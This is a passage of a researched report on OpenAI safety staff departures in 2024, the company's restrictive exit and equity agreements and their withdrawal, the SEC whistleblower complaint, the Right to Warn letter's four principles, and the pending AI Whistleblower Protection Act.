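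Brundage wrote that he could do more useful research outside OpenAI, that he wanted to be less biased, and that he had done what he came to do, NBC DFW reported. He had also lacked time for some important research topics, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. His most quoted line was that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. He said he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time.

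The team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others moved to various teams, according to Quartz. Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, was among those who left. Her work had included research on dangerous capabilities and on whether AI systems might be sentient, and in her farewell message she told colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue it inside the company. The changes of the past year and the loss of so many people had unsettled her, but she also thanked OpenAI for supporting such unusual research. Her message reads more as regret than as protest, though she testified for Musk's side eighteen months later.

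### How many safety staff left

Kokotajlo gave the clearest count in August 2024, when he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. His figures were estimates, made four months after he quit and before Brundage, Adler and Campbell left.

Kokotajlo's figures cover only the researchers who studied the long-term risks of AGI, not everyone who worked on safety. Goldman had reported in May that many dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on some form of AI safety, including the safety of current products. Fortune (2024) blurred this distinction in October when it wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left.

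OpenAI did not offer its own count. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. The company had set up a safety and security committee in May to advise the board. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment researchers had been able to continue similar projects on other teams. But Fortune's sources said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, released that May. This suggests that product testing was short of time too.

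### Those who spoke and those who did not

The departures put people outside the company who knew things its critics could otherwise only guess at, such as how often managers had turned the team down despite the public promise of 20%. Many of them already knew one another. Saunders and Aschenbrenner had both worked on the team Leike ran, and Campbell had worked with Brundage. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote together to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, to say that OpenAI's complaints about it did "not seem in good faith".

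Former employees also no longer had a manager to worry about. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June, all four current OpenAI employees who signed it withheld their names, while five of the seven former ones gave theirs. Former employees were still not completely free to speak. Even Kokotajlo was bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

Most who left said little or nothing against the company in public. Goldman listed eight departures besides Sutskever's and Leike's: the co-founder John Schulman, Todor Markov, Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. None of the eight gave reasons in the article. Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he couldn't speak for them all. He didn't think they had planned anything together, and described the departures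 as "people sort of individually giving up".

The non-disparagement clause is a poor explanation for why anyone who left that summer stayed silent, since OpenAI had dropped it from the standard exit agreement in May. Some may have had no serious complaint, and others may have preferred to get on with their research. Speaking out didn't always lead to joint action. Aschenbrenner criticized OpenAI at length in June and then started an investment fund. A former governance researcher told Goldman that some people worried about AI catastrophe "basically think he sold out".

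Some people who left quietly spoke out later. Markov was only a name on Goldman's list in August 2024, but the following April he was one of the twelve people who filed the court brief.

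## The exit agreements and how they were undone

Until May 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. They also had to keep the terms secret. OpenAI dropped most of these terms within a week of the first press report, and the Right to Warn letter appeared twelve days later.

### What departing staff agreed to

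OpenAI called the exit agreement a "General Release". A departing employee who signs a general release normally gives up the right to sue over anything that happened in the job, often in return for severance pay. Employees who signed OpenAI's 2024 version promised much more (OpenAI, 2024).

| Subject | What the employee agreed to | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Drop all claims against OpenAI up to that date, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing | Claims that the law does not let people give up |
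| Government agencies | Forgo any money if an agency pursued a claim on the employee's behalf | Employees could still file complaints and give information |
| Secrecy | Keep the terms confidential "now and forever" | Lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| Criticism | Make no disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone that were calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation | Legal orders, and labor rights that people cannot sign away |
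| Breach | Pay damages and legal costs, and hand back the equity | OpenAI first had to prove the breach |
| Disputes | Go to private arbitration in San Francisco, not to court | Requests for an injunction |
| Deadline | Sign within seven days, or the offer lapsed | None |

In return, OpenAI let employees keep the vested units they already had. It offered no severance pay or other new benefit.

The ban on criticism had no end date. It also covered true statements, because an accurate remark can still be derogatory. A lawyer might have argued that sober criticism of a safety test was not "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation, but a former employee who relied on that argument and lost would have owed OpenAI uncapped damages.

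*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), the Vox article that first made the exit agreement public, reported that departing employees broke it merely by admitting that it existed. The confidentiality wording is slightly narrower, covering the agreement's "terms and monetary settlement amount". The difference was small in practice, because a former employee could perhaps have mentioned signing a release, but not that it banned criticism, since the ban was one of the terms.

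### How OpenAI could cancel equity or block its sale

The threat to employees' equity came from a separate contract, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was part of the chain of companies through which staff held their units. Under this contract, people who left had 60 days to sign a general release. If they missed the deadline, OpenAI would reduce their units to zero, backdated to the day they left, and they would have to return any payouts received since.

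OpenAI could also remove a member of Aestas whose continued membership it judged "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel that person's vested units at its own discretion. Members could not sell without OpenAI's consent, and the company decided who could take part in each tender offer, so it could keep a former employee from ever selling.

OpenAI used both threats. A second Vox report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, described how staff responded to departing employees who hesitated to sign. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back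 vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers. This threat was more useful to the company because it could exclude him and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

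Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, did not sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he explained what this had cost him in a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk. A user called simeon_c had suggested that donors reimburse him for part of the loss, partly to encourage others to refuse.

Kokotajlo replied that it was hard to put a value on the equity, but it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Another user asked whether this meant $85 in equity for every $15 the family had left, and he said yes. He gave no dollar amount, but press reports have put the equity at about $1.7 million, which would mean the family had around $2 million with it and $300,000 without it.

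He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, although he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet" and was a bit scared of media attention. This is good evidence that he had no campaign in mind when he refused.

Kokotajlo seems not to have lost his equity. He had left in April, so his 60 days had not run out by 23 May, when OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their units whether or not they had signed. His belief that he had given up the equity is therefore compatible with OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's. He still made his decision without knowing that the company would back down.

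### Why leavers did not learn that others objected

People leaving OpenAI had seven days to decide whether to sign the exit agreement, which left little time to find a lawyer who understood the company's unusual equity plan. They could learn little from colleagues who had left earlier, because anyone who had signed had also promised not to discuss the terms. OpenAI changed its argument when one former employee's lawyer objected. Knowing this would have helped others in his position, but most of them had no way to find out.

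The silence of former staff also misled current employees. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that outsiders could easily take the silence to mean that former staff had no serious complaints. Current employees who did have complaints would then have thought they were unusual, and many did not know what they would have to sign when they left.

Even well-informed outsiders struggled to work out the terms. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal, one commenter assumed that he must have lost unvested equity, which people usually give up when they quit. The commenter later corrected this and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Another suspected that the company had tied the sale of vested equity to a secrecy agreement but was "really not confident".

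The agreement can't explain all of the silence, however. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed it. She wrote in response to the *Canaries* post that she had assumed the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. In her experience, people held back criticism more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over those who wanted to work with them, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. Barnes had sold her equity the year before, so OpenAI had less financial leverage over her than over someone who still had savings in its equity.

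### From the first report to the release memo

Vox published its first report on 17 May, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI had not replied to questions before publication, but a spokesperson told Piper afterwards that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

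Altman responded on X the next day. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He said that staff had already been correcting the paperwork for about a month. Former employees who had signed the old version had promised not to discuss it, but Altman said they could contact him if they were worried.

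On 22 May, Vox published the documents. OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, and it apologized for "only changing this language now". The next day it sent them a memo saying that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC reported that the company would also stop enforcing non-solicitation terms.

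The order of events suggests that OpenAI undid the agreements mainly because of publicity. The company may well have started to revise the form in April, as Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, both said. But it made its first public promise after the first Vox report, and it offered to release everyone after Vox obtained the documents.

### How much Altman knew

Altman wrote in his apology, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

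The documents make both accounts harder to accept. Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas contract, dated 10 April 2023, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members. Kwon signed the letter that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself for OpenAI.

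Gizmodo went a little too far in taking this to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he approved the cancellation clause, but not that he was aware of it or knew how staff were using it. The clause is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives often sign contracts that they leave their lawyers to read. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because the threat was one plain sentence in a short letter, and he was the company's general counsel when he signed it.

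Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not directly answer. Some former staff remained unconvinced. One of them, Todor Markov, told a federal court in 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

### Who was still not free to speak

OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticize them. Piper wrote that this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. The group was small, but its members had held some of the most senior jobs at OpenAI and likely knew more about its decisions than most of the people the company released.

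Everyone else still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. They could now say that the company neglected safety, but not necessarily reveal the internal test or meeting behind that view. OpenAI could also still decide who was allowed to sell their equity. When Vox asked about this, the company replied only that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. The reply did not guarantee that they would be invited to sell.

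The release emails caused confusion. OpenAI told some people that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Barnes was unsure what legal force an email had, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. An arbitrator might well have held OpenAI to its written promise, but a cautious person would have wanted a firmer guarantee.

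One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce publicly that they had been released from the non-disparagement clause, but realized that the secrecy clause still seemed to apply. They had to ask human resources for permission to say that the non-disparagement clause had existed, and the company agreed.

By early June 2024, *Canaries* had counted only five people who had publicly reported their release, out of more than 500 who might have signed. The post proposed that former employees say publicly if they were free to criticize OpenAI, so that continued silence would be more informative. It named several people in influential jobs, including Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung of its British counterpart, and argued that the public could not rely on someone to evaluate a company they had promised not to criticize.

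Five out of 500 is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released, because the 500 came from a list of former staff, not from signed agreements. The post had to drop three people from its examples because they said they had never signed. Piper replied that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She had interviewed about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. The company had been less reliable about contacting those who had signed earlier, but they could get a release by writing to human resources.

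Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released, gave ordinary reasons for the lack of announcements. He said most people did not want to attach their names to a controversy, many had no wish to criticize their former employer, and some feared that OpenAI could still retaliate in other ways. Piper's and Hilton's accounts are more persuasive than the low count, although neither could speak for everyone on the list.

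### Whether OpenAI could have enforced the terms

No court is known to have ruled on the agreements. Barnes wrote that she later received legal advice that the whole document was unlikely to be enforceable. OpenAI would have had an answer to each of the two main arguments for that view.

Under contract law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Letting departing employees keep units they had already earned would not usually count, because the units were already theirs. An employer can often impose new terms on current staff in exchange for continued employment, but OpenAI could not offer that to someone who was leaving. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that new staff had no fair warning. Their employment papers mentioned a "general release",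 which people do not normally take to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

OpenAI could have replied that the units had never belonged to employees unconditionally. The Aestas contract had always required a release, so the company gave up its right to cancel the units by accepting one. But the contract described a release of claims about matters up to the date of departure, not a promise to stay silent afterward. It also allowed OpenAI to insist on a release whose "form and substance" it found acceptable. The dispute would probably have depended on whether that discretion let the company add an entirely new obligation, and the former employees seem to have the stronger argument on that point.

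The other argument relies on California law, which bars employers from making workers sign a release to collect wages they have already earned. If vested units count as wages, OpenAI was demanding a signature for something it already owed.

It isn't clear that the units do count, because they were rights to a share of future profits, not money due on the last day of work. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court ruled against an employee who had lost company stock by resigning before it vested, because under the plan's terms he had not yet earned it. Former OpenAI staff could have pointed out that their units had vested. OpenAI could have argued that a plan's terms determine when equity is earned, and that its own terms required a release.

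Even departing employees with a good case had reasons not to challenge the agreement. The dispute would have gone to private arbitration, where the loser normally had to pay the winner's legal fees. If the arbitrator had struck out the ban on criticism, the rest of the agreement, including the secrecy clause, would have remained in force. OpenAI could also exclude someone from a tender offer without involving an arbitrator. Hilton thought suing a critic would have made the company look so bad that the agreement mattered mainly because it made people feel constrained.

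### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The reports in Vox were about public criticism. In June 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. They followed up on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the letter to the press.

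The complainants' lawyer was Stephen Kohn, whose firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024), specializes in whistleblower cases. He was not involved in Lawrence Lessig's work advising the Right to Warn signatories. Kohn wrote his letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the complainants included any of the alumni who campaigned openly, so the complaint is weak evidence that those alumni were working together.

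Kohn's firm listed at least four violations in OpenAI's agreements. One was requiring staff to waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Another was requiring them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). The complainants asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

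The 2024 exit agreement supports the complaint's claim about rewards better than its claim about consent. The agreement expressly allowed former staff to file complaints with any state or federal agency and to give it information. They generally needed written permission from the chief operating officer to disclose confidential information, but the exception for agencies seems to override this requirement. The complaint also covered other employment documents, which may have been stricter.

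Departing employees gave up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. OpenAI could have argued that this referred to compensation from the company, not to whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays out of its own fund. But in 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 over very similar separation agreements, under which staff could file complaints but gave up whistleblower awards. OpenAI could not count on being exempt just because it was private or had never enforced the clause.

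Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No fine or finding against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

### The letters from Congress and OpenAI's answer

Lawmakers from both parties then questioned Altman. The five senators who asked on 22 July about the 20% computing pledge cited The Washington Post's report on the SEC complaint, among other articles, and wanted answers by 13 August. Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August that OpenAI's agreements might be "stifling" employees who wanted to make legally protected disclosures to regulators. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked how the company protected whistleblowers and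 handled conflicts of interest. They wanted to know whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

Altman gave part of his answer on X, in the post where he restated the computing pledge. He wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He did not mention the people with mutual agreements, and he did not promise that former employees could always take part in share sales.

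OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. The policy explains how staff can report a problem inside the company, including anonymously through a hotline, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. It covers much of what Grassley and the SEC complainants had asked about. It offers less to someone who wants to use information that OpenAI considers confidential to warn the public about a risk that involves no lawbreaking.

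## The shared lawyer and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered to represent Daniel Kokotajlo for free. Lessig had previously represented Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents about the harm its platforms did. By mid-June he had 15 clients from OpenAI. Some of them signed the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024, the first public appeal that several former OpenAI employees made together under their own names.

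### How the client list grew

Lessig made his offer after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, that other people were contacting him at the time. He told them, "If you feel similarly to me, here's a good lawyer," according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site.

In mid-June, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, five more than when he wrote about them for CNN a week earlier, which implies he had ten clients then. Zvi, summarizing the CNN article, counted Kokotajlo and ten others, which makes 11. The letter also had 11 signatories from OpenAI, so they and the first clients may have been the same people. However, the podcast page for *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) mentions only that he represented "some of those employees".

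The later figure of 15 clients is more informative because only seven former OpenAI employees signed the letter. If all 15 clients had left the company, at least eight had not signed. Gazetteer SF may have counted some current staff as former, as it did with the letter's signatories, but even then at least four clients had not signed. Some people evidently wanted legal advice without taking a public role, or at least before taking one.

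Lessig said he was looking at "every legal option" to free his clients to speak, including a lawsuit against OpenAI and new legislation. He also relied on the argument that vested equity counts as wages in California, though he seems to have been more confident in it than the law justifies. He admitted that his clients still worried about being liable for what they said.

Ten months later, Lessig filed the request for 12 former employees to be heard in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Most of his 2024 clients have never been identified, so outsiders can't tell how many of them were among the 12.

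### What a shared lawyer can provide

A shared lawyer can help people act together in several ways. Lessig and Kokotajlo confirmed some of them in public, and the rest are inferences.

| What a shared lawyer can give | Evidence in this case | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A single place to refer people | Kokotajlo gave Lessig's name to people who contacted him | Documented |
| Confidential advice | Lessig said he could not reveal what he was telling his clients | Documented, though not what he advised |
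| A shared reading of the risks | Lessig said everybody had the same worry about liability | The worry is documented; common advice is inferred |
| A way to join without being named | Six people signed the letter anonymously, and most clients are unidentified | Inferred: nobody has said that Lessig handled the anonymous signatures |

The secrecy clause in the exit agreement made an exception for lawyers but not for former colleagues, so confidential legal advice mattered more than usual. A lawyer who advised 15 former employees could compare what OpenAI had told each of them and, with his clients' permission, share it with the others. Nobody has confirmed that Lessig did this.

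Sharing a lawyer can also create conflicts of interest, which the lawyer has to watch for. For example, a current employee who wants to keep their job may need the opposite advice from a former employee who wants to talk to a newspaper. People who share a lawyer also don't necessarily know each other. The letter is better evidence of joint action because its signatories had to agree on a text.

### How the letter came together

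According to AIWI, the Associated Press named two organizers, Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler. Ziegler worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and helped develop techniques later used in ChatGPT. He left before Kokotajlo arrived in 2022.

Ziegler and Kokotajlo may have met through AI safety research outside the company. Ziegler went on to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and to METR, while Kokotajlo had come to OpenAI from another AI safety organization. A New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, also linked some of the former employees to effective altruism, a movement that has become concerned with preventing existential threats from AI. Neither man is known to have explained how they came to work together.

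AIWI acknowledges in its sympathetic and fairly detailed account that very little else about the group's formation is public. The New York Times wrote that the group had "rallied in recent days". Kokotajlo wrote that some people who had recently resigned had come together, but Ziegler had left three years earlier. If the group started only after the first Vox report, it had 18 days to write the letter and find the other signatories. It could have started earlier, since Kokotajlo's post about his equity had already attracted attention on 11 May. There is no public account of who wrote the first draft, who approached the current employees, how many people declined or whether Lessig helped with the wording.

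The letter's launch was planned. The letter had its own website, with separate email addresses for the press and for everyone else. The New York Times covered it the day it came out, in a report that included an interview with Kokotajlo. He also posted a statement on X explaining why he had resigned. This coordination took a few weeks at most and isn't evidence that the group intended to stay together.

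### The argument and the four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its argument on risks that AI companies had already acknowledged, from greater inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". It supports this list with quotations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the American and British governments, and from earlier open letters, some about harms such as biased algorithms and others about extinction. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, said he hoped that people on both sides of that divide would support the proposal.

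The signatories also argued that AI companies knew much more than outsiders about their models' abilities and the quality of their safeguards. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", of which OpenAI's was an obvious example, would be enough to change this.

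The signatories reasoned that until governments supervised the companies, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who took the complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought the letter's signers were too pessimistic about the law. He said that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that could protect an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). But Kohn was talking about reports to the authorities,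 so it remained unclear whether the exceptions would protect someone who went to the press. An employee would also have to take the risk of reporting before knowing whether a court would agree that they were protected.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
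2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with the right expertise.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

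OpenAI had already given up much of what the first principle forbids. But the signatories also objected to "hindering any vested economic benefit", which could include leaving critics out of share sales, something OpenAI had not promised to avoid. The second principle went well beyond the company's own hotline, which had existed only since April 2024. Staff would have been able to check that the reporting system was anonymous and use it to reach people outside the company.

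Under the conditions of the fourth principle, staff should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and they should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". No such process existed when the letter came out, so a company that accepted the principle would have had to tolerate public disclosures until it created one.

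### Who signed

Of the 11 signatories from OpenAI, five former employees gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ziegler, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Some press reports give different totals, such as The New York Times, which counted nine people from OpenAI.

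Kokotajlo said that the current employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Hilton said this was partly because the agreements staff signed on joining OpenAI had meant they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. OpenAI had recently withdrawn this term, but it could still fire people and sue them for damages. It had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak less than two months earlier.

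The four people who signed anonymously were about half a percent of the 770 staff OpenAI had in November 2023. That number is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed with them, because signing was risky even without a name attached. OpenAI could have tried to identify the four by looking at who had been talking to Kokotajlo.

Nanda stressed that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers. He signed partly to show that the demands applied to every frontier AI company, not just OpenAI.

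Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Jan Leike signed the letter, though the New York Times reported that their departures had prompted other former employees to speak out. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Russell called it "quite brave and effective" because it came from insiders.

Among the named signatories, Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, according to AIWI. Both organizations work on questions about advanced AI. Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Nanda leads a Google DeepMind research team that studies what neural networks learn internally.

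### The dispute over confidential information

Hilton made the most practical case for the fourth principle, in a statement that Zvi reproduced. AI companies mostly reassure the public with voluntary commitments. OpenAI, for example, had published a Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests its models for severe risks. Hilton thought the framework was thorough and well drafted, but commercial pressure might leave staff too little time to carry it out properly, and outsiders would not know. An employee who saw the company break its commitment could complain only to the company.

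According to Zvi, Saunders and Ziegler explained that the signatories also meant the fourth principle to make companies create a better channel. A company that fears public disclosures has a reason to build a confidential process that employees trust, because under the fourth principle employees would then have to try it first. Without the threat of public disclosure, the company could promise a process and never build one. Lessig compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools.

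Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter a serious mistake. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection and that public discussion of AI risk was important. But he thought releasing an AI laboratory's confidential information could be dangerous, even when done with good intentions. He also thought the signatories wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgment. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

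Achiam also worried that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they expected the researchers to reveal what they heard. The researchers would then know less about upcoming products and have less chance to change them. In his experience, leaders of AI laboratories had let staff talk openly about catastrophic risk as long as they kept company secrets.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her view of ethical concerns before a launch, knowing she might delay or stop it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that a company can welcome internal objections, but weaker evidence about public disclosure, because arguing against a launch in a meeting doesn't make the concerns public.

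"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, since the signatories limited the principle to information about risks and asked people not to disclose more than necessary. But Achiam had a point about who would decide. The signatories did not define an adequate process or explain how to tell when one had failed, so in practice the employee would have judged both. They also explicitly protected trade secrets in the third principle but not in the fourth. A technical detail that showed why a model was dangerous could easily also be a trade secret, and companies and staff would have disagreed over which principle applied.

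Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He didn't believe that a company could credibly promise not to retaliate against people who published its secrets. In an extreme case, he wrote, employees should break the rules and accept the consequences, but he thought it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. His distinction between dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit is useful because a company could agree not to sue or take away equity and still dismiss someone it no longer trusted with secrets.

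### The lack of specific evidence

Other critics complained that the signatories had revealed little. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton found only one specific accusation in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times, about a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson denied at the time that the test had used any OpenAI model.

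Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, and he couldn't publish documents to support it. Newton accepted that secrecy agreements might explain why the accusations seemed thin. But he criticized people who sign such letters for failing to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, or to describe what safe development would involve. He preferred a 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner published the same day.

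Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a “Right To Warn” About Looming Trouble*, attributed the departures of OpenAI's safety staff to unease about process, not to a secret and dangerous breakthrough. If he was right, the evidence would have been of ordinary problems, such as a rushed test or a review that managers ignored, rather than a single shocking document to leak. Much of that evidence would have been confidential.

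When the Hard Fork hosts pressed Kokotajlo for examples, he answered that people could understand the dangers of AGI from public information. This weakened his case for a right to reveal secrets, since it implied that people could argue AGI was dangerous without them. The case is stronger for information about whether a company keeps its safety promises. For example, outsiders could not have worked out from public research how much computing power the Superalignment team received.

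### How OpenAI and its competitors responded

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the company's safety record and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society, but did not say whether OpenAI would accept any of the four principles. She also pointed to the company's hotline and its safety and security committee, although neither gave staff a way to reach regulators or an independent organization. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments. Google declined to comment.

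Some practices changed over the following months, but the letter was not always the cause. Anthropic disclosed in July 2024 that it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, three days before the letter appeared, so the publicity about OpenAI's exit agreements is a more likely cause. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI, which campaigns for such policies, still found it unclear whether the people who handled complaints were independent enough of the legal department, human resources and executives.

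The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, now includes whistleblowing in its ratings of AI companies. In the January 2026 edition, AIWI reported, Anthropic scored ten out of ten for stating explicitly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven, and Meta and xAI scored zero. These ratings reflect the letter's first principle more than its fourth, since a company can score well without promising to tolerate an employee who gives confidential information to a newspaper.

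### From the letter to legislation

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report certain dangers, security weaknesses or violations of federal law. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. This would fill the gap in whistleblower law that the signatories had complained about.

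The bill would also make restrictive secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and let them sue in federal court instead of private arbitration. Successful claimants could recover twice their lost pay, plus legal fees. These protections would have made OpenAI's exit agreement much less intimidating. But the bill would not meet the signatories' most controversial demand, the freedom to disclose confidential information publicly. Grassley's office was concerned with disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

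Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

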